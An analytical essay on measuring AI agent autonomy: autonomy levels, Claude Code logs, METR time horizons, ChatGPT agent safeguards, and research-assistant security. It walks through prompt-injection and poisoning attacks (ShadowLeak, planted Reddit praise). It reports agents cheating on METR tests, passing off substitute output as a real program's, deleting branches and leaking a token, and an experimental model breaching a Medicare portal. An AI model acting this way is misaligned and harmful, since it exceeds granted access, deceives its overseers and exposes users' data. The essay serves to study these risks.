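Suppose the tasks are three research questions, and graders score each report by the percentage of the expected points it covers. All numbers in this table are invented.

| Help from the user | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
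| None (L5) | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| Approvals and logins (L4) | 90 | 80 | 65 |
| Feedback on plan and sources (L3) | 90 | 85 | 80 |

With a pass mark of 80, the system fails the first two rounds and passes the third, so the tester rates it L3. With a pass mark of 65 it would be L4, and with 60 it would be L5, even though its design is the same. A better model with the same interface would also pass earlier and get a higher level. This is a problem for Feng and colleagues, who want to measure autonomy separately from capability, because their test measures how much help a system needs, which depends on both.

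Gemini Deep Research would cause a different problem, because it produces no report until a user clicks "Start research". In the next round, a user clicks the button without reading the plan. If the report passes, the test would place the product at L4, since the user only gave approval, while the table in the essay places it at L3. The table is based on what users can contribute and the test on the least they must do for the report to pass, so neither shows what most users do.

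The test is meant to support what Feng and colleagues call autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working system with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the system behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, perhaps a government agency or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own private tests and certify the system's maximum level. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for editing databases would have to renew it.

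Certificates could help developers combine agents, since a group of only L1 agents would wait for someone to assign work. (The "user" in the scheme can itself be an AI system.) A funder or regulator could also use certificates to exclude agents above a certain level, but it would be a mistake to consider only the level.

### A report-writer at the top of the scale

A higher level on the scale means less user involvement, not necessarily more danger. The L5 example is a "fully autonomous" agent that makes every decision and accepts no input, but its output is a report on the economy. OpenAI's Operator could spend its user's money, yet it is at L2 because the user can take control of the browser at any point.

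Feng and colleagues would say this is a misreading. They treat autonomy and agency as separate levers for governing AI, so an agent that runs unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but little agency. They also accept that L5 may be acceptable in a closed environment, where the system's actions can't affect the outside world.

The reply is sound, and the scale is better because it measures only one thing. That is also why a certificate has to name the tools as well as the level. But the essay defines levels only for user involvement, not for agency, so someone who wants to know whether an L5 report-writer is safe to leave alone has to judge its agency without comparable guidance.

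The harm an L5 system can do also depends on its tools. The imaginary system in the L5 example has full access to its user's computer, including the files and a terminal for typing commands. Feng and colleagues have it write only a report, but with those tools it could also delete a folder by mistake, and no user would be there to stop it until somebody noticed the log. A deep-research product with read-only tools has the same autonomy but can do much less damage.

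A difference of one level doesn't always matter much. Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent that can earn money on its own and an L4 agent that needs approval first. They point out that the two carry similar risks if a user can give that approval with a click.

### Whether approving a plan sets the goal

Gemini Deep Research also requires only that click from its user. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", in which users who have lost interest approve whatever appears. They raise it as a problem for L4, but it applies just as well to a research plan. Google's product team tells users not to overthink the first prompt, since they can always change the plan, and recommends the product for going "from zero to understanding a subject deeply". A person starting from zero will struggle to notice what a plan leaves out. For example, someone who has never read about AI and employment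 won't notice that a plan lacks a step on how the effects differ by age.

A plan can still help users set goals by leading them to a more precise aim than the one they typed. One participant in the Cocoa field study said the structured plan made them think harder about what they were looking for. Gemini's plan can have the same effect if the user reads it and knows enough to object.

But a plan is limited by what the user knows when approving it. Researchers in both Cocoa studies often revised their plans after seeing the first results, because only then did they know what they wanted to explore. Gemini's users approve the plan before there are any results. They can shape the goal by adding wages to the plan or removing investment, but if the system then finds two studies that disagree about wages, it decides without the user whether to look for a third and which of them to put first.

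## Claude Code usage logs and what running time shows

Once a Gemini user approves the plan, the system works alone for five to ten minutes. Some of the most detailed public data on how long AI works alone come from a coding agent, and they suggest that running time is a poor measure of what a system can do on its own.

Claude Code is an agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands to make a change a programmer has described. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it can analyse only single tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a message. The figures on duration come from Claude Code and those on irreversible actions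 from the API, so they don't describe the same agents.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

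The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The figure declined somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the decline came from these new users and from people returning from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. If so, the figure partly reflects who is using Claude Code.

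A 20-minute research run is about 27 times as long as the median coding turn and close to the 99.9th percentile of turn length in September 2025. Anthropic's Research mode, which runs for up to 45 minutes, roughly matches that percentile's January peak. If running time measured autonomy, an ordinary literature search would be more autonomous than almost anything programmers do with Claude Code.

But the coding agent can do damage in those 45 seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a remote server. It also uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database. None of these actions takes long, and a research run that changes nothing outside its workspace couldn't do any of them, however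 long it ran.

Most of what a coding agent does is easier to undo. Programmers usually use version control, which records each change so they can review and reverse it. Anthropic had Claude classify actions on its API, and Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic also sampled individual calls, which gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps. If an agent makes 99 reversible calls while preparing an email and then sends it, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though the email can't be unsent.

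### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks by default before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic explains this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input anyway. Some interruptions don't require close attention, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users were reading along during the other 91% of turns.

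Approving each step may protect users less than it seems. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people click so often that they stop paying attention. ChatGPT agent's confirmation prompts also depend on users paying attention. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because most of the proposed steps may have been fine. Still, Anthropic considered the problem serious enough to build an "auto mode", in which a second model checks the riskier actions in place of the user. In tests, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts but arguably worse for people who read each one carefully.

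Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it does this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. A research assistant could do the same, for example when it finds two studies that disagree. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, but even a poorly timed question lets the user influence the work after the first results are in.

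On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These shares are probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified a person's involvement. But a customer's staff may also review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

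### Three meanings of duration

People use "how long it runs" for at least three different quantities.

*Running time*, the clock time defined earlier, is roughly what Anthropic's turns measure.

*Task horizon* is the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

*Time without a chance to intervene* is the longest stretch during which a person who wanted to stop or redirect the system couldn't.

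In 2025, users of OpenAI's deep research couldn't redirect a run until it finished, which could take up to half an hour. Since February 2026 they have been able to redirect it partway through, so the time during which someone at the screen can't intervene has dropped to almost nothing, even if the run takes just as long. By contrast, Claude Code's "headless" mode has no interface for asking the user anything, so even a one-minute run may leave nobody able to redirect it.

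The figures above cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also covers only interactive sessions, but acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. The 45-second median therefore excludes non-interactive work, which people are least likely to be watching.

Users also need enough time to intervene. Someone watching Claude Code can stop it at any moment, but deleting a branch takes about a second, so they can realistically prevent the deletion only if Claude announces it first.

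Running time and task horizon are easy to confuse because both are measured in minutes and hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this estimate with the 99.9th percentile of running time in Claude Code, which was by then about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

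The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns could already be five-hour tasks. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff's sessions, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

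### How METR measures task horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *t*:

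*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

*t*ₚ = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose *h* is four hours. The 80% horizon is then one hour if *β* is 1, but only 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5. A system can therefore have a headline figure of four hours even if one would trust it with only 15 minutes of work.

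The recent figures are uncertain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was below that limit, at about 12 hours. However, the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking this number literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and METR more often had to guess how long those take people.

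In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The test result depends almost entirely on how cheating attempts are scored.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
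| No data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Equal multiples on this scale don't mean equal increases in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

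Time horizons are also shorter on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% horizon for this work near two to four hours, well below what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. METR would agree with part of this, since its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

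METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), moves towards messier work by adding tests of judgement and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Weighing conflicting sources in a research report is probably closer to these tests of judgement than to fixing a bug, so a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean that one can hand a model 12 hours of reading.

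### Whether a long run should worry anyone

Long runs are a concern mainly because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and the steps are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *sⁿ*. At 99% per step, that's 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The formula underestimates the chance of success, since agents catch some of their own mistakes. But a research assistant that misreads a page early on may base its next ten queries on the misreading. A user who isn't watching won't notice, and the longer report takes longer to check.

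Running time also depends on hardware, which is an argument against using it to measure autonomy. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 20-minute run consisted entirely of generating output, it would now take 8 minutes, with the same queries, the same pages and the same number of choices made without the user. It would look less autonomous, and the user would have 12 fewer minutes to step in. Splitting the work among subagents has the same effect. Perplexity's slow runs in launch week weren't more autonomous if busy servers caused the delay.

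Counting the actions a system takes between human inputs avoids this problem, because a faster chip wouldn't change the count. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that a prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 8 when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

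Anthropic's rules of thumb for its research assistant add up to 20 to 60 tool calls for a comparison. By this rough count, such a run is two to six times as long as the average coding turn, rather than 27 times. Nearly all of its steps are searches and page visits.

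## ChatGPT agent and the power to act on websites

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could visit web pages and make payments in the same run. The number of actions in a run is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the run could do, because a page visit and a payment each count as one action.

According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI merged deep research with Operator because Operator couldn't write detailed reports and deep research couldn't work through interactive websites or open pages behind a login. OpenAI had also noticed that many people were giving Operator tasks better suited to deep research. The new agent had a browser in which it could click and type, a text-only browser for reading, a terminal for running code, and read-only connectors to accounts such as Gmail. Before it could act in one of those accounts, the user had to take over the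 browser and log in.

### What the agent could do that deep research couldn't

OpenAI's launch examples for ChatGPT agent included buying ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, booking trips and rearranging meetings. OpenAI warned on its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, that once a user had signed the agent in to a website, it could also share files and change account settings. By clicking in the same way, the agent could send an email or delete a document.

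These actions differ a lot in how easily someone can undo them. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a slide deck | Delete it | Nothing |
| Delete a file | Restore it from the bin or a backup | The loss, if no copy exists |
| Move a meeting | Move it back | Confusion among people who saw the change |
| Book a table or an appointment | Cancel | A fee, or a lost slot |
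| Buy something | Return it, if the seller agrees | Postage, lost time, sometimes the whole price |
| Share a private file | Withdraw access | Copies that other people have made |
| Send an email | No reliable way once someone has read it | Whatever the reader now knows |

The order mostly depends on how many other people have to cooperate. Users can delete a draft by themselves, but they need the restaurant to accept a cancellation and the shop to accept a return. Deleted files are the hardest to place because recovering them depends on whether a copy exists. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training agents to reverse their own changes after long runs while leaving the user's work alone, and reports much better results than with earlier models.

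### How often the safeguards worked

When it launched Operator, OpenAI had already given mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" as a reason for its safeguards. ChatGPT agent kept most of them. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before finalising any action that affects the state of the world, and to refuse some tasks outright. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives these rates:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, GPT-4o version | Operator, o3 version |
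|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before an action that calls for it | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asks before a financial transaction | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Asks before changing permissions, e.g. on a shared document | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Asks before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, e.g. account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |
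| Refuses banned financial tasks, e.g. gambling | 97% | not reported | not reported |

The 91% is low compared with the figures for critical actions. In a run with five actions that require confirmation, the chance of at least one skipped confirmation is about 38% if the misses are independent. OpenAI says the 91% is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures came from faults in the test, so 38% is probably too high. The measurement also varies slightly. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had reported 94% rather than 92.1% for the o3 version of Operator.

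The results for critical actions are more reassuring because those actions are the hardest to undo. The agent fails to ask for confirmation so rarely that one user may never see it happen. But even if it asks 99.9% of the time, a service that sends a million high-stakes messages would still send about a thousand without asking.

These rates reflect only missed confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% while causing the approval fatigue that Anthropic described in Claude Code. OpenAI's later system card also reports unnecessary requests for confirmation.

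ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. A confirmation prompt would probably catch most of the transfers that the agent should have refused. But the user who asked for the transfer also answers the prompt, so the prompt protects against the agent's mistakes better than against the user's.

Other safeguards didn't rely on the model's judgement. ChatGPT agent kept Operator's "Watch Mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away, so someone had to watch it for the rest of the run once it was logged in to email or a bank. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations, so that a malicious page couldn't trick the agent into leaking them. And it restricted the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets.

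### Why OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology

ChatGPT agent also got a higher risk rating than deep research had five months earlier. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better.

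One might assume that the rating had to do with the agent's new power to act. Most of the evidence points to what it could find out. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI, found it about as good as o3 on tasks that don't benefit much from consulting several sources, and better on tasks that do. On ten very hard questions that depend on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. (SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, which flatters the newer system.)

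Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that wouldn't refuse their requests. They rated it close to a subject-matter expert at retrieving and explaining information, but weaker at tasks that involved using tools. In one SecureBio test, it failed to install a program for designing proteins, wrote its own substitute scripts, and presented their output as the program's. But it partly succeeded at a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, so its ability to act had some relevance.

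In hacking tests, where the ability to act matters most, the agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below High. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* also concludes that the agent's results on dangerous capabilities resemble those of earlier models. Removing its ability to act on websites, such as by making purchases or bookings, would probably not have changed its biology rating, because a report-writing assistant with the same model and the same access to the literature would raise much the same concern.

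### Finding a flight and booking one

ChatGPT agent starts out the same way whether a user asks it only to find and compare flights or also to book one.

| Step | Find and compare | Find, compare and book | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search airline and comparison sites | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Enter dates and airports | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| 3. Compare prices, times and baggage rules | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo |
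| 4. Show the options | Yes, and the run ends | Perhaps | Nothing to undo |
| 5. User signs in to the airline's site | No | Yes | Yes, by signing out |
| 6. Choose a flight and a seat | No | Yes | Yes, by leaving the page |
| **7. Submit name, birth date and passport number** | No | Yes | **No, the site has them** |
| 8. Pay | No | Yes | Depends on the fare |

Step 7, which gives the site the passenger's details, is the first step that nobody can undo, and it comes before any payment. It hardly matters on the right airline's site, since the passenger has to provide these details to fly, but on the wrong site it could do more harm than any other step. OpenAI was concerned that the agent might type personal information into a form when the user didn't expect it, and manually tested eight risky tasks. The agent passed all eight, but that is too few to show that such mistakes are rare.

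Some fares let the buyer undo step 8 by cancelling for free for a while, but the cheapest often don't, so an agent told to find the lowest price will tend to pick the purchase that is hardest to reverse.

The two runs also differ in what the user checks. If the agent overlooks a baggage fee, the first user has a list of flights and may notice the mistake before paying. The second user may see only a prompt with the chosen flight and its price, which lets them authorize the payment but doesn't show whether the agent compared the flights properly. If the agent always showed the comparison first, at step 4, the second user would have the same chance to catch the mistake.

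### From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

By late 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent and was directing its users to ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July 2026. Operator's website had already closed, and OpenAI announced the retirement of Atlas, its web browser, on the day Work launched. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), Work can spend hours on a project, and a second model reviews important actions involving connected tools before they happen.

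Work's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, could at first do less than the agent it replaced. At launch, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said the browser could find flights on public pages but couldn't sign in or pay. The second flight request would have stopped at step 5. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't get past the login, and asked OpenAI to restore the old abilities.

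OpenAI did so on 25 August. Notebookcheck pointed out that the company's documentation had said the opposite shortly before. The browser now keeps users signed in for later tasks. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT asks before actions that "could be hard to reverse" or that create a financial, legal or similar commitment. This is closer to a test of reversibility than the 2025 rule, which covered anything that affects the state of the world.

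ChatGPT can fail to sign in to a website even when it has permission. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer couldn't get sign-in to work at all in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, ChatGPT signed in to a site with a simple password form, but the reviewer had to take over to solve the puzzles another site uses to keep out bots.

Other companies sell similar agents, including Google's Gemini Tasks and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, came to the web and mobile phones two days before ChatGPT Work launched, according to Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects*.

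### Does the label belong to the model or the deployment?

In August, the cloud browser gained the power to book a flight, and the entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mentions no new model. If "assistant" and "agent" describe what a system may do to other people's records and its user's money, they have to describe how it is deployed, including which accounts it can reach, what permissions it has and when it must ask the user. The model alone doesn't determine any of these. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates this one product at levels L2 to L4 because users could take over the browser, give feedback or let the agent carry on.

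This argument had a weak point in 2025, because OpenAI had trained the model itself to ask for confirmation. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI moved much of that behavior into a written confirmation policy, which the model is trained to follow and which OpenAI supplies in the instructions that precede a conversation. Developers can write their own policy, alongside OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. Two products built on the same model can now ask for confirmation at different points because their instructions differ.

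That change also supports the opposing view. If a few lines of text control when a system asks the user before acting, editing them can make it ask less often, so a label of "tool" or "agent" based on those lines may not last. OpenAI cites the ability to update its policy rapidly as an advantage because it can fix problems without retraining, but it can loosen the policy just as fast.

OpenAI has loosened several restrictions. Watch Mode stopped ChatGPT agent on sensitive sites when the user walked away. Work's browser can keep working in a signed-in account after the user has closed the computer, though it pauses when it needs input or confirmation. Since 14 September 2026, new connections to health records have followed the user's general permission setting by default. Unless users have changed that setting, ChatGPT can consult their health data without asking each time, but it still asks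 before emailing any of it. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. Two weeks later, it introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Users define what their dots may do on their own.

Such labels do expire, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean they belong to the model. A withheld permission is also different from a missing tool. No setting would have let deep research buy a ticket in February 2025, while ChatGPT Work needs only a login and approval. The current settings are enough for someone booking a flight tonight, but a foundation deciding what to fund for the next three years should also ask what the system could do after one change to those settings, and who can make that change. If an outside body had certified in July that the cloud browser couldn't sign in or pay, the certificate would have been out of date in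 less than seven weeks.

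## When gathering information has side effects

A research assistant that can't sign in or pay can't buy the wrong ticket, but gathering information can still cause harm. In 2025, security researchers got ChatGPT's deep research to pass data from a mailbox to an outside server without sending an email. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government server while looking for a health statistic. These cases are evidence against the usual argument for read-only systems, which is that they can do no lasting harm because the worst outcome is a bad report that the user can delete.

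### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page or document that a system mistakes for an instruction and follows. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the pages it fetches as text, and has to infer which parts to follow.

OpenAI's system card distinguishes between a research assistant writing a wrong report, such as one that recommends the wrong product, and leaking private data, such as an access key that the user pasted into the question along with some code.

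Before releasing deep research, OpenAI tested five kinds of attack, each in a text-only and a multimodal version. Each was designed to make the model perform a task unrelated to the user's question, such as naming a random location, advertising a website or translating something. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages and sample sizes.

| Attacks | Successes before mitigation | Successes after mitigation |
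|---|---|---|
| All text-only attacks | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| All multimodal attacks | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |
| Worst single type (random location, multimodal) | 5 of 27 (18.5%) | 1 of 38 (2.6%) |

The overall improvement is clear, but the figure for the worst type is uncertain, because one success in 38 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones it tested.

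A bigger limitation is that every attack in these tests tried to produce a wrong answer, and none tried to extract data. OpenAI relied partly on its rule against opening arbitrary web addresses to prevent leaks, but a few months later that rule failed to stop a leak.

### ShadowLeak

Deep research originally had no access to email. By June 2025 users could connect it to Gmail, and the security company Radware tested what a hostile email could do. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a mailbox containing an ordinary message with an employee's name and address, and a message from the attacker with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asks deep research to go through the day's emails, it reads both messages, then opens a web address that contains the employee's details, which sends them to the attacker's server.

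The user didn't have to click on anything and saw no sign of the leak. The request also came from OpenAI's computers, so security software at the user's company couldn't have caught it.

Deep research blocked Radware's first attempts. A later version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. This is consistent with OpenAI's low rates, because OpenAI measured how often a prepared set of attacks succeeded, whereas Radware kept revising one attack until it worked. A real attacker would behave more like Radware and would need only one leak, so a low average success rate isn't very reassuring.

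ChatGPT's answers have limits on images, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on where the agent could send data. That seems to conflict with the system card from four months earlier, and neither document explains the difference. OpenAI may have applied the rule differently once it added more tools, or the rule may have had a gap from the start.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings later that month. The attack was a demonstration, and Radware sells products that protect against such attacks. Radware also warned that the same method would work through Google Drive, Outlook and other connected services. This was an inference, but a reasonable one, since outsiders can put text into those services too.

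The leak required only permission to read the mailbox and open a web page, so limiting deep research to read-only access to Gmail wouldn't have prevented it.

### Reports that repeat planted text

An outsider can also influence a report without giving the system any instructions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied what happens when someone adds praise for a made-up business or product to a page that anyone can edit or comment on, such as a Reddit thread. The system treats the advertisement as a customer's opinion. Because the text contains no instructions, a model that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages may still repeat it.

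Someone may be able to manipulate a research assistant in this way without knowing in advance what it will search for. Zhang and colleagues found that different searches on a topic often lead to the same few pages. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

They tested three research systems with public code (STORM, OmniThink and Co-STORM, the panel-discussion system described earlier) on 176 questions covering 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. For each system and topic, they chose the user-editable page that came up most often. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to that page's snippet before the system received it. They left the page itself unchanged because editing it could have misled real people.

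If *E* means that the system retrieved the altered page and *M* that its report named the invented item, then

Pr[*M*] = Pr[*E*] · Pr[*M* | *E*]

because no report named the item unless the system had retrieved the page.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Reports naming the invented item, out of those runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
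| Reports naming the invented item, out of all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The range of 38–51% of reports in the paper's abstract covers only runs that retrieved the page. Across all runs the range is 22–37%, which is still a lot for one short sentence on one page.

Success also depended on the topic. When the altered page came up, an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are more sceptical of unknown currencies. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 46 of Co-STORM's reports (10%) named a compound that doesn't exist.

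The test probably overstates the risk for research in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose topics where people rely on other users' advice. The systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

For commercial products, Zhang and colleagues could only count citations. About 12% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited were user-generated, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's product. This suggests that OpenAI's product is less exposed, but a system can also be influenced by pages it reads and doesn't cite.

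The obvious defence is to block sites with user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this makes reports worse, but they measured very little loss, with Co-STORM's average quality score falling from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about how hard it is to cancel a subscription, but less so for one about tax law.

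Filtering out suspicious text worked poorly. The planted sentences were more fluent than real comments, so a filter for odd-sounding text would have removed the real ones. A reader would not notice much either, because a manipulated report closely resembled the one the same system wrote without the planted text. According to the paper, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit have already recognised attempts to plant text and changed how they moderate.

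### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, nobody is known to have planted anything. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked a model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. The model examined the portal's source code and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account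 or password.

According to OpenAI, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records, and Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that hold them.

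In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
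| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might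 have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The system was an experimental model for internal use, not ChatGPT's deep research or any other released product, and it lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It could also evidently do things that the deep research of February 2025 couldn't, such as send a server requests it had designed itself. The incident therefore doesn't show that a commercial research assistant would break into a government portal, or how often one might.

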